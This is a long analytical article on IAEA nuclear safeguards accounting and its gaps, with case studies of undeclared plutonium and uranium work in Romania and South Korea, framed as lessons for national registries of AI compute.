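# Undeclared nuclear work in Romania, South Korea, Egypt and Taiwan, and what it implies for accounting for publicly held AI compute

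## How states account for nuclear material, and how work can go unreported

Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, verifies that countries keep their uranium, plutonium and thorium out of nuclear weapons. Most safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 1970. Every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promises not to make nuclear weapons and to conclude a safeguards agreement, under which the state reports its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the reports. Each state keeps its own records of this material, and the inspectors start from those records.

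Accounting for nuclear material depends heavily on the national authority that keeps the records. Work can go unreported because the authority does not know what an institute is doing, or because it knows and does not say. In Romania, South Korea, Egypt and Taiwan, state research institutes did nuclear work that never appeared in the reports to the IAEA. A national registry of AI chips would have the same problem with government laboratories and universities.

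### The material, and how much of it matters

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 is called low enriched uranium. Uranium with 20 per cent or more is called high enriched uranium, which the IAEA treats as usable in an explosive without further enrichment.

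When uranium sits in a reactor, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which is mixed with intensely radioactive fission products. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium or uranium from those products. Irradiated fuel is too dangerous to handle directly, so chemists work on it in a hot cell, a shielded room with remote-controlled tools. Hot cells are also used to make medical isotopes and examine fuel, so an inspector can conclude little from finding one.

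For planning, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in high enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 contained in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in processing and are not critical masses. They are also not a threshold for reporting. If a laboratory holds one gram of plutonium, one eight-thousandth of a significant quantity, its government must still account for it unless the IAEA has agreed to exempt it.

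### From the laboratory ledger to Vienna

The common template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. Its terms bind a country only once that country has signed its own agreement. South Korea's agreement, published in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 31 October 1975* (1976), follows the template closely, including the duty to "establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of all nuclear material".

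Accounting starts with the operator, the institute or company that runs a facility. The operator divides its premises into material balance areas, each a building or part of one, where staff can measure every transfer in or out and take stock of what is inside. For each area, they keep a ledger that records what material is in each batch, how much there is, when it moved and where it went. They record plutonium and enriched uranium in grams, and natural uranium and thorium in kilograms. The state must ensure that these records are kept for at least five years, but the IAEA learned of the plutonium Romania separated in 1985 only after seven.

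Operators answer to a national authority, which runs the state's accounting system for recording, controlling and reporting nuclear material. On paper, the authority does more than forward operators' reports. The IAEA's glossary lists licensing, national inspections, audits and independent measurements at operators' sites among its tools. The 1972 model covers most of this in a single clause, which calls for provisions to ensure that the accounting procedures work correctly. Each state largely decides for itself how closely its authority checks operators.

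The authority then reports to the IAEA, beginning with an initial report on all nuclear material subject to the agreement. It describes the stock on the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and the state has 30 days from that date to send it. South Korea's agreement entered into force on 14 November 1975; on the model's timetable its list would describe holdings on 30 November and leave Seoul by 30 December. From this list the IAEA draws up a unified inventory for the whole country, whatever the origin of the material, and later reports add to that inventory or subtract from it. An item that the first list leaves out therefore tends to stay out. (The accounting codes do include one for "accidental gain", meaning unforeseen material that turns up in an area, but somebody has to find the material and choose to enter it.)

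The state then files inventory change reports, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which a change occurred or the operator established it. Changes include imports, exports, shipments between areas, losses, discards and nuclear production, which is the creation of plutonium or other fissionable material in a reactor. An institute that irradiates a few uranium pellets therefore changes the national inventory, even if it never opens them. Each report must include short notes explaining the change from the operating records, so anyone who reports a false loss must also invent a reason for it.

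The last step is inspection. In a routine inspection, IAEA staff check the state's reports against the operator's records and measure the material themselves, but under the IAEA's model agreement they may go only to agreed "strategic points" and to the records. They normally give a day's or a week's notice, depending on the material, though they may make some visits unannounced. The limit on routine inspections is lowest for small holders. An area that holds no more than five "effective kilograms", and handles no more than that in a year, may be inspected at most once a year. One effective kilogram is 1 kg of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, so this limit would apply to a laboratory with 4 kg of plutonium, which is half a significant quantity.

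### What the arithmetic can and cannot catch

The operator periodically takes a physical inventory, and the state sends the IAEA a material balance report. If a laboratory begins a period with 50 kg of natural uranium, receives 10 kg and ships out 15 kg, its books should show 45 kg. If the staff find only 44 kg, the 1 kg difference is called "material unaccounted for", and the inspectors ask whether measurement error can explain it.

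Now suppose a chemist in the same laboratory brings in 3 kg of uranium that the state never declared, irradiates it, dissolves it and removes everything before the stocktaking. The books show 45 kg and the staff find 45 kg, so the balance closes. Material accountancy is good at detecting the removal of material from a declared stock, but it doesn't count material that was never in that stock. The IAEA gives a very similar case as its example of misuse, in which someone irradiates undeclared uranium targets in a safeguarded reactor and then takes them out.

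If the chemist uses declared uranium instead, the count comes up short, and hiding the work requires a false entry, such as an inflated discard or a shipment that never happened. The distinction matters in the individual cases because a missing entry and a false one are different kinds of evidence about who knew.

Besides the accounts, the IAEA has design information, which a state must supply for each facility. It covers the facility's purpose, capacity, location, layout, flow of material and accounting procedures. The state must send it as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new facility, and must report relevant modifications in advance. Inspectors use this information to decide where to measure and where to put seals or cameras. An institute that converts a declared storeroom into a chemistry line without reporting the change defeats the inspection plan, even if it weighs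 its material honestly.

The definition of a facility is less clear at laboratory scale. It covers reactors, reprocessing plants and isotope separation plants without naming a minimum size, as well as any location that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram. It does not settle whether a glove box in which someone separates half a gram of plutonium is a reprocessing "plant". States must still report places that do not count as facilities, but in much less detail: a general description of the use, an address and the accounting arrangements.

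### Where the duty to report begins, and who may ask to be excused

Reporting requirements for uranium increase as it is processed. The model agreement excludes material in mining and ore processing. After that, a state must tell the IAEA about imports and about exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, unless they are for specifically non-nuclear purposes, but it need not account for what it holds at home. The full procedures begin when nuclear material has a composition and purity suitable for making fuel or for enrichment and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. They also apply to imports of such material, or of nuclear material from later in the fuel cycle.

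That point is easy to find in a country with separate mines, mills and conversion plants, because a truck carries the material from one site to another. It is harder to find in a research institute, where chemists refining a small amount of uranium from ore can reach it between two benches in one room, with no shipping paper to record the moment. Somebody has to make a technical judgement that the product is now pure enough, and the people best placed to do so are usually the ones running the experiment.

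There are also exemptions based on use or composition. They cover gram quantities in the sensing parts of instruments, recoverable material in non-nuclear activities such as making alloys and ceramics, and plutonium with more than 80 per cent plutonium-238. Other exemptions are based on quantity, with caps on the total exempt material a country may hold at any one time. The table lists those caps beside the significant quantities.

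| Material | Most that a state may hold exempted | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg, a limit shared with all enriched uranium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | within the same 1 kg, counted as weight × enrichment | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | within the same 1 kg, counted as weight × 5 × enrichment² | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5% | 10 tonnes in total | 10 tonnes (natural) |
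| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or below | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

The formulas weight the material by its usefulness for a weapon. The shared kilogram covers about 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or 125 kg enriched to 4 per cent (1 ÷ (5 × 0.04²) = 125). The limit for natural uranium equals a full significant quantity, while the limit for plutonium is an eighth of one. The IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the agency, may raise the limits for all states alike.

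The procedure matters more than the numbers. Small quantities are exempted only "at the request of the State", so a country with half a gram of plutonium and no exemption on file must account for it as usual. If an institute wants to process exempted material together with safeguarded material, safeguards apply to the exempted material again. The accounts record plutonium in whole grams, so a batch of 0.3 g would round to zero, but that is not a ground for exemption.

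### Correct declarations and complete ones

An inspector can ask whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning the listed items are there in the listed amounts, and whether it is complete, meaning the state has listed everything it had to. Weighing the listed drums tests correctness but not completeness, because the state may have left out other drums, or the buildings that hold them.

The basic undertaking in the IAEA's model agreement has always covered all nuclear material in all peaceful activities under the state's jurisdiction or control anywhere, whether or not the state has declared it. But the IAEA later acknowledged that until the 1990s the system "focused mainly on nuclear material and activities declared by the State". Some governments preferred this and objected to "fishing expeditions".

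The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in 1991 changed their minds. Iraq had run the programme through the 1980s while under a safeguards agreement, and it came to light only after the Gulf War, when the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors access to any place and any person. David Fischer, whose history of the agency is excerpted in the IAEA Bulletin's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997), stressed that Iraq had used clandestine plants that nobody suspected or watched, rather than diverting declared material. The accounting had not failed at its own task, but it did not cover those plants.

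The first reform needed no new treaty, because the 1972 model agreement already provided for special inspections. These let the IAEA go beyond the routine inspection effort or the routine locations when it considers the state's information inadequate. In 1991 and 1992 the Board reaffirmed that this right extends to confirming that a state has reported everything it should. But this power is limited, because the IAEA must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. A dispute goes to the Board or to arbitration, although the Board can demand urgent action in the meantime. When North Korea's plutonium figures did not match the IAEA's analyses, the Director General asked for a special inspection and North Korea refused. The Board then found the country in breach and reported it to the Security Council, but in 1997 the IAEA still lacked a full picture of the programme. Hans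 Blix, Director General at the time of the reforms, also pointed out that inspectors could not search whole countries without knowing where to look.

Environmental sampling helps with that. An inspector wipes a surface with ultraclean cloth, and a laboratory analyses the composition of the particles collected, some only micrometres across. Handling uranium or plutonium leaves traces whose isotopes can show what sort of work was done, perhaps years earlier. Inside a hot cell, the facility's staff take the wipes by remote manipulator while the inspector directs them. In 1995 the Board approved sampling wherever inspectors already had access, no-notice inspections at strategic points, and access to records from before an agreement entered into force.

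The rest required new legal authority, and in May 1997 the Board adopted a model additional protocol, a further agreement that each state may choose to accept. A state that accepts it declares much more about its nuclear activities, and inspectors may visit any place on a nuclear site, decommissioned facilities and other locations that the IAEA identifies. Several provisions address the gaps described above. States with a protocol report on uranium mines and concentration plants, on uranium that has not yet reached the starting point, and on the quantity, use and location of much of the material that the IAEA has exempted. They also declare certain research on enrichment, reprocessing and other steps of the fuel cycle. But the definition of that research excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", and an institute can describe many experiments that way.

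Even with all this, the IAEA cannot measure whether a country's declaration is complete. It first tried to verify completeness in South Africa, after the government disclosed that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. South Africa opened its sites and operating records, and the IAEA team examined them in detail and found no indication that the declaration was incomplete. A finding of completeness cannot be stronger than that, and this one required the government's cooperation.

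### Three meanings of "missed"

When somebody says that a national accounting system missed an experiment, the word can cover three quite different situations.

In one kind of case, the national authority did not know about the work. The scientists recorded nothing, or something misleading, and the authority had no other source of information. This is most likely where the authority relies on the operator's paperwork or is too close to the people it supervises. The IAEA's model agreement makes a minor allowance for this by including, among the criteria for how intensively to inspect, the extent to which operators are "functionally independent" of the national accounting system. An authority housed inside the country's main nuclear institute may be able to inspect every operator except that institute. Licensing, surprise inspections and a separate budget for the authority are the obvious remedies.

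The authority may instead have known about the work and thought no report was due. There are many possible reasons under the rules, and some are valid. For example, the uranium may not have reached the starting point of safeguards, or the work may have ended before the agreement took effect and left no material behind. Other reasons are mistakes, such as treating a tiny amount as exempt when nobody had asked for an exemption. Better inspection of the institute would not help in these cases, because the authority already had the facts. It needed to read the rules correctly or make a habit of asking the IAEA.

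The last possibility is that part of the state directed the work. The authority may then help conceal it, or its superiors may not tell it about the work. The agreements let a state remove material from safeguards for a permitted military use such as naval propulsion, but only if it informs the IAEA and makes an arrangement with it. Better forms or better-trained accountants won't stop a government that skips this step to keep a weapons option open, so detection has to come from outside the reporting chain.

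These differences matter much less for judging whether the state kept its agreement than for deciding what to fix. Material is undeclared if the state had to report it and did not, whatever officials in the capital knew. A government that directed secret work has every reason to say that some scientists acted alone, so its own account cannot settle who was responsible. It helps to know who paid for the equipment, who signed for the material, and whether the operator's records contradict the state's reports or just don't mention the work.

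A case can also fall into more than one category. A ministry can fund an experiment that the safeguards office never hears about. An authority that did not know about the work at the time may learn of it years later and fail to report it, so the date it found out can matter as much as the date of the experiment.

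## Romania: plutonium separated in 1985 and reported by a new government in 1992

On 29 April 1992 the Romanian authorities reported undeclared nuclear work to the IAEA and asked it to send inspectors. They had discovered that researchers had done laboratory-scale work on reprocessing nuclear fuel under Nicolae Ceausescu, the Communist leader who fell in the revolution of December 1989.

The main public record of what followed is a letter of barely a page from Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, dated 2 July 1992. The United Nations circulated it as *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1992). Blix wrote that the inspectors had confirmed the experiments, which took place in December 1985 and separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. He had told the Board of Governors the same on 17 June, seven weeks after Romania's report. Romania itself had asked for the visit, which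 was a special inspection, the kind North Korea later refused.

A hundred milligrams of plutonium is one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity, but Blix wrote that Romania still had to report it under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. That agreement had been in force since October 1972, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets Romania*, so the obligation predated the 1985 work.

### One fuel rod at Pitesti

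Blix did not name the institute or anyone who worked there. In *Proposed Agreement for Cooperation Between the U.S. and Romania*, a paper for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American official Carlton Stoiber (1998) placed the work at the Institute for Nuclear Power Reactors in Pitesti, north-west of Bucharest. Staff there reprocessed nuclear material from a single fuel rod, which they had secretly irradiated in the institute's US-supplied TRIGA research reactor.

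Pitesti was a known nuclear site. The European Nuclear Society says the institute there dates from 1971 and that its main task is scientific and technical support for Romania's nuclear energy programme. Reactors and hot cells are normal equipment for such work.

Stoiber put the plutonium at two milligrams, a fiftieth of Blix's figure, and did not explain the difference. Either amount would have rounded to zero in the accounts, but Blix's figure is the better one to use because his inspectors had examined the case, while Stoiber was summarising it in a parenthesis more than five years later.

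The origin of the rod matters more for the accounts, and neither man gave it. *Romania Special Weapons*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, describes the work as extraction from irradiated research reactor fuel. If that means fuel from the reactor's own core, the rod was presumably on the books, and someone had to explain afterwards what became of it. Stoiber's description better fits a rod that staff put into the reactor for this work. That rod might never have been on the books, in which case every later inventory would have matched the records. It is therefore unclear whether the Romanian accounts contained a false entry or left the rod out.

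### Ceausescu and the bomb

The claim that the experiment belonged to a weapons programme comes from secondary accounts; neither Blix nor Stoiber made it. FAS states that Ceausescu pursued a covert weapons programme, but adds that little public information exists about it. The historian Eliza Gheorghe also writes in *Romania's nuclear negotiations* (2012) that Romania had such a programme in the late 1970s and 1980s.

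In April 1989, Ceausescu told a Communist-led organisation that Romania had the technical ability to make nuclear weapons but was "firmly resolved" to fight against them (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1989). A few weeks later, a West German magazine cited the first half of the remark as proof of a weapons programme. Larry Watts (2016) disputes that reading and objects that the magazine left out the second half, which the wire report includes. Ceausescu's claim of technical ability did have some basis, because staff at Pitesti had separated plutonium more than three years earlier.

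The secrecy is probably better evidence than the speech. Romania's treaty obligations did not forbid reprocessing, and the institute could have done the same chemistry openly under safeguards. Whoever kept it secret expected trouble, though not necessarily from the IAEA. The United States supplied the TRIGA reactor's highly enriched uranium but stopped in the late 1980s because, according to FAS, it feared that Romania might divert the uranium to weapons. Declaring a reprocessing experiment might have led the United States to stop sooner, whatever the purpose of the work. The experiment shows an interest in the skills that a weapons programme would need, but not that the government had decided to build a weapon.

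### The committee that ran the programme and inspected it

In 1985 the State Committee for Nuclear Energy was responsible for both promoting and controlling nuclear work in Romania. According to the official history of the present regulator, the National Commission for Nuclear Activities Control (CNCAN), a 1969 decree made the committee the body that "implements the policy of the party and state in the nuclear field". The decree, which became law the next year, also strengthened the committee's role in authorising and controlling nuclear activities. The inspectorate was part of the committee. A 1974 law extended the committee's powers to all nuclear activities in the country.

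The committee also had full powers until 1990 to coordinate, budget and control atomic research and production, according to the historians Mihai and Mironov in *Dictionarul Institutiilor*. An inspector who found something wrong at a research institute would have reported it to the organisation that funded the research.

CNCAN does not mention the safeguards accounts in its history, but the committee or its inspectorate probably kept them, since no other body had comparable powers of control.

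The committee may not have known about the fuel rod. Dissolving one rod costs little, and an institute that already had a reactor and hot cells would not have needed to request special equipment. But the work required both reactor operators and chemists, and the committee set budgets and issued permits, which would have made the work harder to miss. Stoiber's word "clandestinely" does little to settle the question, because the staff may have been hiding the irradiation from their own inspectorate, or only from the IAEA and the Americans.

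According to Blix, the Romanian government said the experiments took place in "the time of the former regime". That was accurate, and also convenient for the new government. Blix did not indicate that his inspectors had looked into who ordered the work. Safeguards required them only to confirm the experiments and the plutonium, which they had done.

### Heavy water from Norway

In 1986, the year after the Pitesti experiment, Romania was involved in another nuclear breach, one that is harder to blame on a few scientists. Norway sold Romania 12.5 tons of heavy water that year. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in place of ordinary hydrogen. It allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such reactors can make plutonium for weapons.

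By May 1988 the Norwegians suspected that Romania had secretly re-exported the shipment. *Norway's Heavy Water Scandals* (1988), an article in the Oslo newspaper Aftenposten, gave the probable destination as India or Israel. The Los Angeles Times noted in *The World* (1989) that Norway, which had been investigating sales including the one to Romania, stopped exporting heavy water in March 1989 except in tiny amounts for research.

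Norway later confronted India with official Romanian records. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, says in *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* that these records proved all 12.5 tons had gone to India through Romania in 1986. India denied it. *Absurd charge*, in Down To Earth, reports that the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, P K Iyengar, replied that India made and even exported heavy water and had no need of Norway's. A claimed lack of motive is weak evidence compared with shipping records from the country that handled the goods. The Wisconsin Project also cites a 1988 report by India's state auditor on the country's shortage of heavy water. Norway announced in 1992 that it had no legal means to make India return the shipment.

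Diverting the heavy water broke Romania's promise to the seller, but it was not a failure of the nuclear accounts, because heavy water is not nuclear material and Romania's safeguards agreement did not require the accounts to include it. Official records of the diversion existed, so part of the Romanian state knew about it. That makes it more plausible that someone senior also approved the plutonium work at Pitesti, but there is no direct evidence that anyone did.

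### Twenty-eight months

By early January 1990, the new government had dissolved the State Committee for Nuclear Energy and given its nuclear energy duties to the Ministry of Electric Energy. According to CNCAN, the government created the new commission on 8 January, and it took over all the assets and liabilities of the old inspectorate. Separate bodies were therefore responsible for promoting and controlling nuclear energy within weeks of the revolution, but the government did not report the plutonium separation to the IAEA until the end of April 1992.

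The Board thanked Romania for coming forward "upon discovery of the non-compliance", which implies that the government reported the experiment as soon as it learned of it. Blix gave no date for the discovery, so this can't be checked. If the old inspectorate had kept a file on the experiment, the new commission should have inherited it in January 1990. Either no such file existed, nobody read it, or somebody read it and delayed reporting the experiment.

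The delay was quite possibly innocent. The commission was new, and the government placed it under the Ministry of Environment before the end of the year. The staff who had done the experiment knew the most about it and had little reason to volunteer information. The records may also have been sparse, since the aim had been to leave no trace in the accounts.

The timing suggests that Romania may also have disclosed the work because it wanted nuclear cooperation with other countries. Romania and the United States initialled an agreement on nuclear cooperation in April 1992, the same month as the report to the IAEA. Romania wanted American fuel for the Pitesti reactor, which had been shut down from 1989 to 1991. During 1992 it also signed up to the export guidelines of the main nuclear suppliers. A government seeking acceptance of this kind has a reason to clear up old violations before somebody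 else finds them. This is conjecture, though, and according to Stoiber, news of the disclosure interrupted the American review of the agreement when it was nearly complete.

### Thanks from the Board and conditions from Washington

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out how the Board responds to a breach. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, lists the steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). The inspectors report to the Director General, who passes the matter to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

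In June 1992 the Board noted Blix's report of non-compliance, said it was satisfied that Romania had taken corrective action, and thanked the new government. It decided to report the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly "for information purposes". Blix did not describe the corrective action. Romania was itself a member of the Board from 1991 to 1993.

A report to the Security Council need not lead to sanctions. Goldschmidt gives the example of Libya, which the Board reported in 2004 for information only and which suffered no penalty as a result. The Board had treated Romania similarly in 1992, for a far smaller breach, but it later chose not to report South Korea or Egypt at all.

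The practical consequences came from the United States, which consulted Romania and the IAEA after the disclosure to confirm that steps had been taken to prevent a repetition. Congress held hearings in 1992 and 1993. Romania needed two presidential waivers to become eligible again for American nuclear exports and for support from the US export credit bank. A three-way agreement with the IAEA then covered fuel for the reactor. The broader cooperation agreement became less urgent and was still unsigned in January 1998, when Stoiber recommended it again.

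Romania's delegate did not mention Pitesti when he addressed the IAEA's General Conference that September, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1993). He urged every country to accept comprehensive safeguards. He also promised to strengthen the national regulator and asked for help with nuclear legislation, but he gave the safety of the Cernavoda power station, then under construction, as the reason.

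The legal reforms came slowly. In 1996 a new nuclear law replaced the 1974 act, and in 1998 CNCAN stopped reporting to the environment ministry and began reporting directly to the government. Romania's additional protocol entered into force in July 2000. A 2003 law gave the regulator its own income, mainly from authorisation and inspection fees.

### What the inspectors had to go on

Blix credited the disclosure to the new government's "own initiative". No public account describes an inspection, a stocktaking or a discrepancy in the reports that led to the disclosure. The United States had cut off the reactor's fuel, but its stated concern was the highly enriched uranium in that fuel, and there is no sign that it knew about the plutonium.

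The IAEA was unlikely to detect the separation by its routine methods, because its inspectors could check ledgers and fuel at agreed points but did not yet take environmental samples. Wipes from the hot cells might have revealed the separation later, if the regime had survived and let inspectors take them. The heavy water was easier to trace because Norway knew how much it had sold and wanted to know where the water had gone. That affair became public while Ceausescu was still in power. No foreign supplier had a comparable record of the plutonium, and the IAEA learned of it only when the new government chose to report it.

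## South Korea: the plutonium experiment of 1982 and the unreported uranium metal

In South Korea, unlike in Romania, the IAEA found the first evidence itself. In 1997 it found two particles of uranium with plutonium from a hot cell in Seoul. They came from an experiment that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a state laboratory, had done in 1982. It took the IAEA six years after finding the particles to get an explanation.

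The fullest record is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), an eight-page report to the Board by the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei. South Korea's admission that KAERI had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 prompted the report. By then the IAEA was also asking about older unreported work: the plutonium experiment, the production of uranium metal and a test of chemical enrichment.

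### Five pins of depleted uranium

KAERI made a five-pin fuel assembly containing about 2.5 kg of depleted uranium at its Daejeon site. Staff moved it to the institute's TRIGA Mark III research reactor in Seoul and irradiated it for 82 days between July and December 1981. In April and May 1982, scientists took the assembly apart in a hot cell and dissolved it. They put part of the solution through solvent extraction based on PUREX, the standard process for separating plutonium from irradiated fuel, and then tried to purify the plutonium by ion exchange.

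South Korea told the IAEA that the irradiation had produced 0.7 g of plutonium in the assembly, and the agency's own assessment was of the same order. South Korea said the chemists had ended up with a solution of uranium, plutonium and probably fission products. It did not know how much plutonium was in the solution but expected less than 40 mg, under 6 per cent of what the reactor had made.

Other published figures are less reliable. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past*, reported the whole 0.7 g as separated, which confuses the total with the amount separated. NTI's *South Korea Nuclear Overview* puts the extracted plutonium at 0.3 g, and the Korean press in 2004 reported a government figure of up to 86 mg. All of these amounts are far too small for a weapon, since even 0.7 g is less than one eleven-thousandth of a significant quantity.

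About 98 per cent of the plutonium was plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers want. This is weak evidence of the work's purpose, because briefly irradiating depleted uranium produces such plutonium regardless of intent.

### What South Korea reported, and when

South Korea reported the assembly correctly until the chemistry began.

| Date | What happened | What South Korea reported |
|---|---|---|
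| 20 July 1981 | KAERI moved the assembly to the reactor in Seoul | The transfer, notified at the time, with an inventory change report on 31 July |
| July to December 1981 | The reactor irradiated the assembly | The irradiation |
| April and May 1982 | Scientists dissolved the assembly and extracted plutonium | Nothing |
| 31 May 1982 | The assembly no longer existed | An inventory listing with the assembly still in the reactor core |
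| 30 September 1983 | KAERI still held the solutions | A "measured discard" of an unirradiated assembly |
| 1984 to 1987 | KAERI dismantled the equipment and moved it to Daejeon with the product and waste solutions | Nothing |

The May 1982 listing may have been a lie, or a clerk may have copied an old entry without looking in the core. A physical inventory listing is supposed to record what staff find when they take stock, so either the staff skipped the check or somebody ignored the result.

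The discard is more serious. KAERI had used declared uranium, so a later stocktaking would have come up 2.5 kg short without some entry to remove the assembly from the records.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and Technology blamed a clerical error. On a handwritten form, staff entered F, for fresh fuel, instead of G, for irradiated fuel, according to 이's Korean magazine article *‘우라늄 0.2g 농축’ 파문*. Kerr reports in *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* that the ministry also claimed to have reported the experiment in 1983, but with an error that caused confusion.

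The wrong letter would explain only the word "unirradiated". With the right letter, South Korea would have reported discarding an irradiated assembly, but not that scientists had dissolved it and extracted plutonium. KAERI had not got rid of the material either, since IAEA inspectors found the uranium–plutonium solution and sealed it in 2004. The wrong letter also does not explain the listing sixteen months earlier.

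The IAEA also had a chance to catch the false entry at the time. South Korea had already reported the irradiation, so after September 1983 the agency held two incompatible statements about the same assembly. An analyst in Vienna could in principle have noticed the contradiction without visiting Seoul. ElBaradei did not say whether anyone had.

### A declared reactor with an undeclared use

The experiment took place at a declared reactor site. In June 1982, weeks after the experiment, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff reviewed South Korea's safeguards to help decide on American nuclear exports. Their *Safeguards Country Analysis Republic of Korea* (1982) lists the TRIGA Mark III among the reactors that South Korea had declared and for which detailed inspection arrangements were in force. The staff recorded its uses as research, isotope production and engineering training.

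South Korea did not report the change of use. It should have sent the IAEA updated design information showing the separation process and the layout of the main equipment. Inspectors relying on the old description would have had little reason to look for plutonium chemistry in the hot cell, which made the false entries harder to detect.

The ministry was also poorly placed to check on KAERI. According to the NRC, South Korea set up a separate Nuclear Regulatory Bureau in 1979, but in 1981 merged it back into the bureau responsible for nuclear development. From that year, when the assembly went into the reactor, the same organisation promoted and regulated nuclear work, as in Romania. The NRC staff also assessed South Korea's accounting system, but the space for that assessment is blank in the released copy.

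Chang Soon-heung, a professor of nuclear engineering, said that scientists were unfamiliar with the reporting requirements and could not tell when they were breaking them. This is plausible for some of KAERI's other work, but less so for the plutonium experiment. KAERI's assembly was recorded correctly in the accounts within eleven days of the move to Seoul, so somebody involved knew how to report it.

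### From two particles to an explanation

In November 1997, the IAEA found two particles of slightly irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium in environmental samples from the reactor's hot cells. The reactor ran mostly on fuel enriched to about 70 per cent, so the particles probably did not come from its ordinary fuel. The five-pin assembly would have been an obvious source, but South Korea had written it off as unirradiated, so the particles matched nothing the country had declared.

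The IAEA treated the result with caution because routine sampling at hot cells was still fairly new. It raised the matter with South Korea in December 1999, 25 months after the finding, and South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. The agency then waited 46 months for results from further samples, which confirmed the finding in October 2003. It asked for an explanation in December 2003 and received one in a letter dated 31 March 2004.

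Nearly 22 years passed between the experiment and the admission. The IAEA had no physical evidence for the first fifteen and a half years. The remaining six years and four months are harder to excuse. Caution over two particles was reasonable, since a false accusation would have damaged both the agency and the new technique, but a second set of samples should not have taken until 2003.

Better evidence may not have been the only reason for the admission. South Korea's additional protocol had taken effect six weeks before the letter, and the government was preparing a much wider declaration of its nuclear work. KAERI could expect more visits and questions whatever it said about the particles.

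Kang, Suzuki and Hayes (2004), in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, write that KAERI allowed the sampling even though the safeguards agreement did not require it to. That is debatable, because in 1995 the Board had approved sampling wherever inspectors already had access. If KAERI did have a choice, the people who let the inspectors in may not have known about the experiment, or may have assumed that no trace would remain after fifteen years.

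### Who knew, and what the records could have settled

South Korea told the IAEA that the scientists acted out of scientific interest, without the government's knowledge or authorisation. Kang and colleagues largely accept this. They write that KAERI did not tell the ministry in 1982, and that the ministry seems to have known nothing until 2003, although rumours had circulated among American intelligence officials since the early 1980s.

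But the IAEA had brought up the particles in December 1999. From then on the South Korean authorities had a specific reason to question KAERI, even if they had known nothing before. They may have asked and received a false answer, or may not have pressed hard. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that researchers had tried to block inspections and cover up evidence. If so, the researchers may also have deceived the ministry.

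A source in Vienna told Kerr of doubts about the official account because the experiments took place in government facilities. This argument is weak on its own, since a ministry can own a laboratory without knowing what happens in one of its hot cells. The experiment also needed only a small assembly and equipment that the IAEA called "rudimentary".

South Korea had started a nuclear weapons programme in 1974 and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, then ended the programme in late 1976 under American pressure. As at Pitesti, fear of an American reaction could explain the secrecy whether or not the work was meant for weapons.

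Operating records might have helped decide between these possibilities. A laboratory notebook or technical report could have shown who approved the work, how much solution the scientists processed, how much plutonium they recovered and who received the results. South Korea said no such records remained. One of its officials told Kerr that the scientists involved had died or left the country.

Some knowledge of the experiment survived at the institute, however. South Korea gave the IAEA the number of pins, the months in which the scientists dissolved them and the type of process they used. The reactor's irradiation history survived, but it would not normally contain details of the later chemistry. Those details must have come from another document or from someone's memory.

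The IAEA learned a good deal without the records. Its sample analysis showed that the separation took place no later than 1982. The irradiation history limited how much plutonium there could have been, and the dismantled equipment appeared capable of recovering small amounts of pure plutonium. The agency's preliminary view was that KAERI had done only one such experiment in Seoul. But particle analysis cannot show whether a director signed a form or whether anyone used the results, and in November 2004 the agency was still asking South Korea about the results and their use.

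The five-year minimum for keeping safeguards records had run out about ten years before the IAEA found the particles, so the absence of records does not prove that KAERI destroyed them to hide something.

### 154 kg of uranium metal

The IAEA learned of the uranium metal while tracing the material KAERI had used in its laser experiments. South Korea's declaration of August 2004 had left out some of the conversion work. South Korea then told inspectors that it had made about 154 kg of natural uranium metal in the 1980s, about 1.5 per cent of a significant quantity of natural uranium.

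Two laboratories produced the metal. According to South Korea, a third, larger laboratory made only depleted uranium metal. KAERI dismantled all three in 1994.

In *A matter of serious concern*, his September statement to the Board, ElBaradei (2004) said that South Korea had not declared the three facilities. Two months later, the IAEA said instead that South Korea had failed to send updated design information for them. The later wording implies that the agency already had some description of the facilities. If so, the uranium metal production, like the plutonium experiment, was unreported work at a facility that South Korea had already declared.

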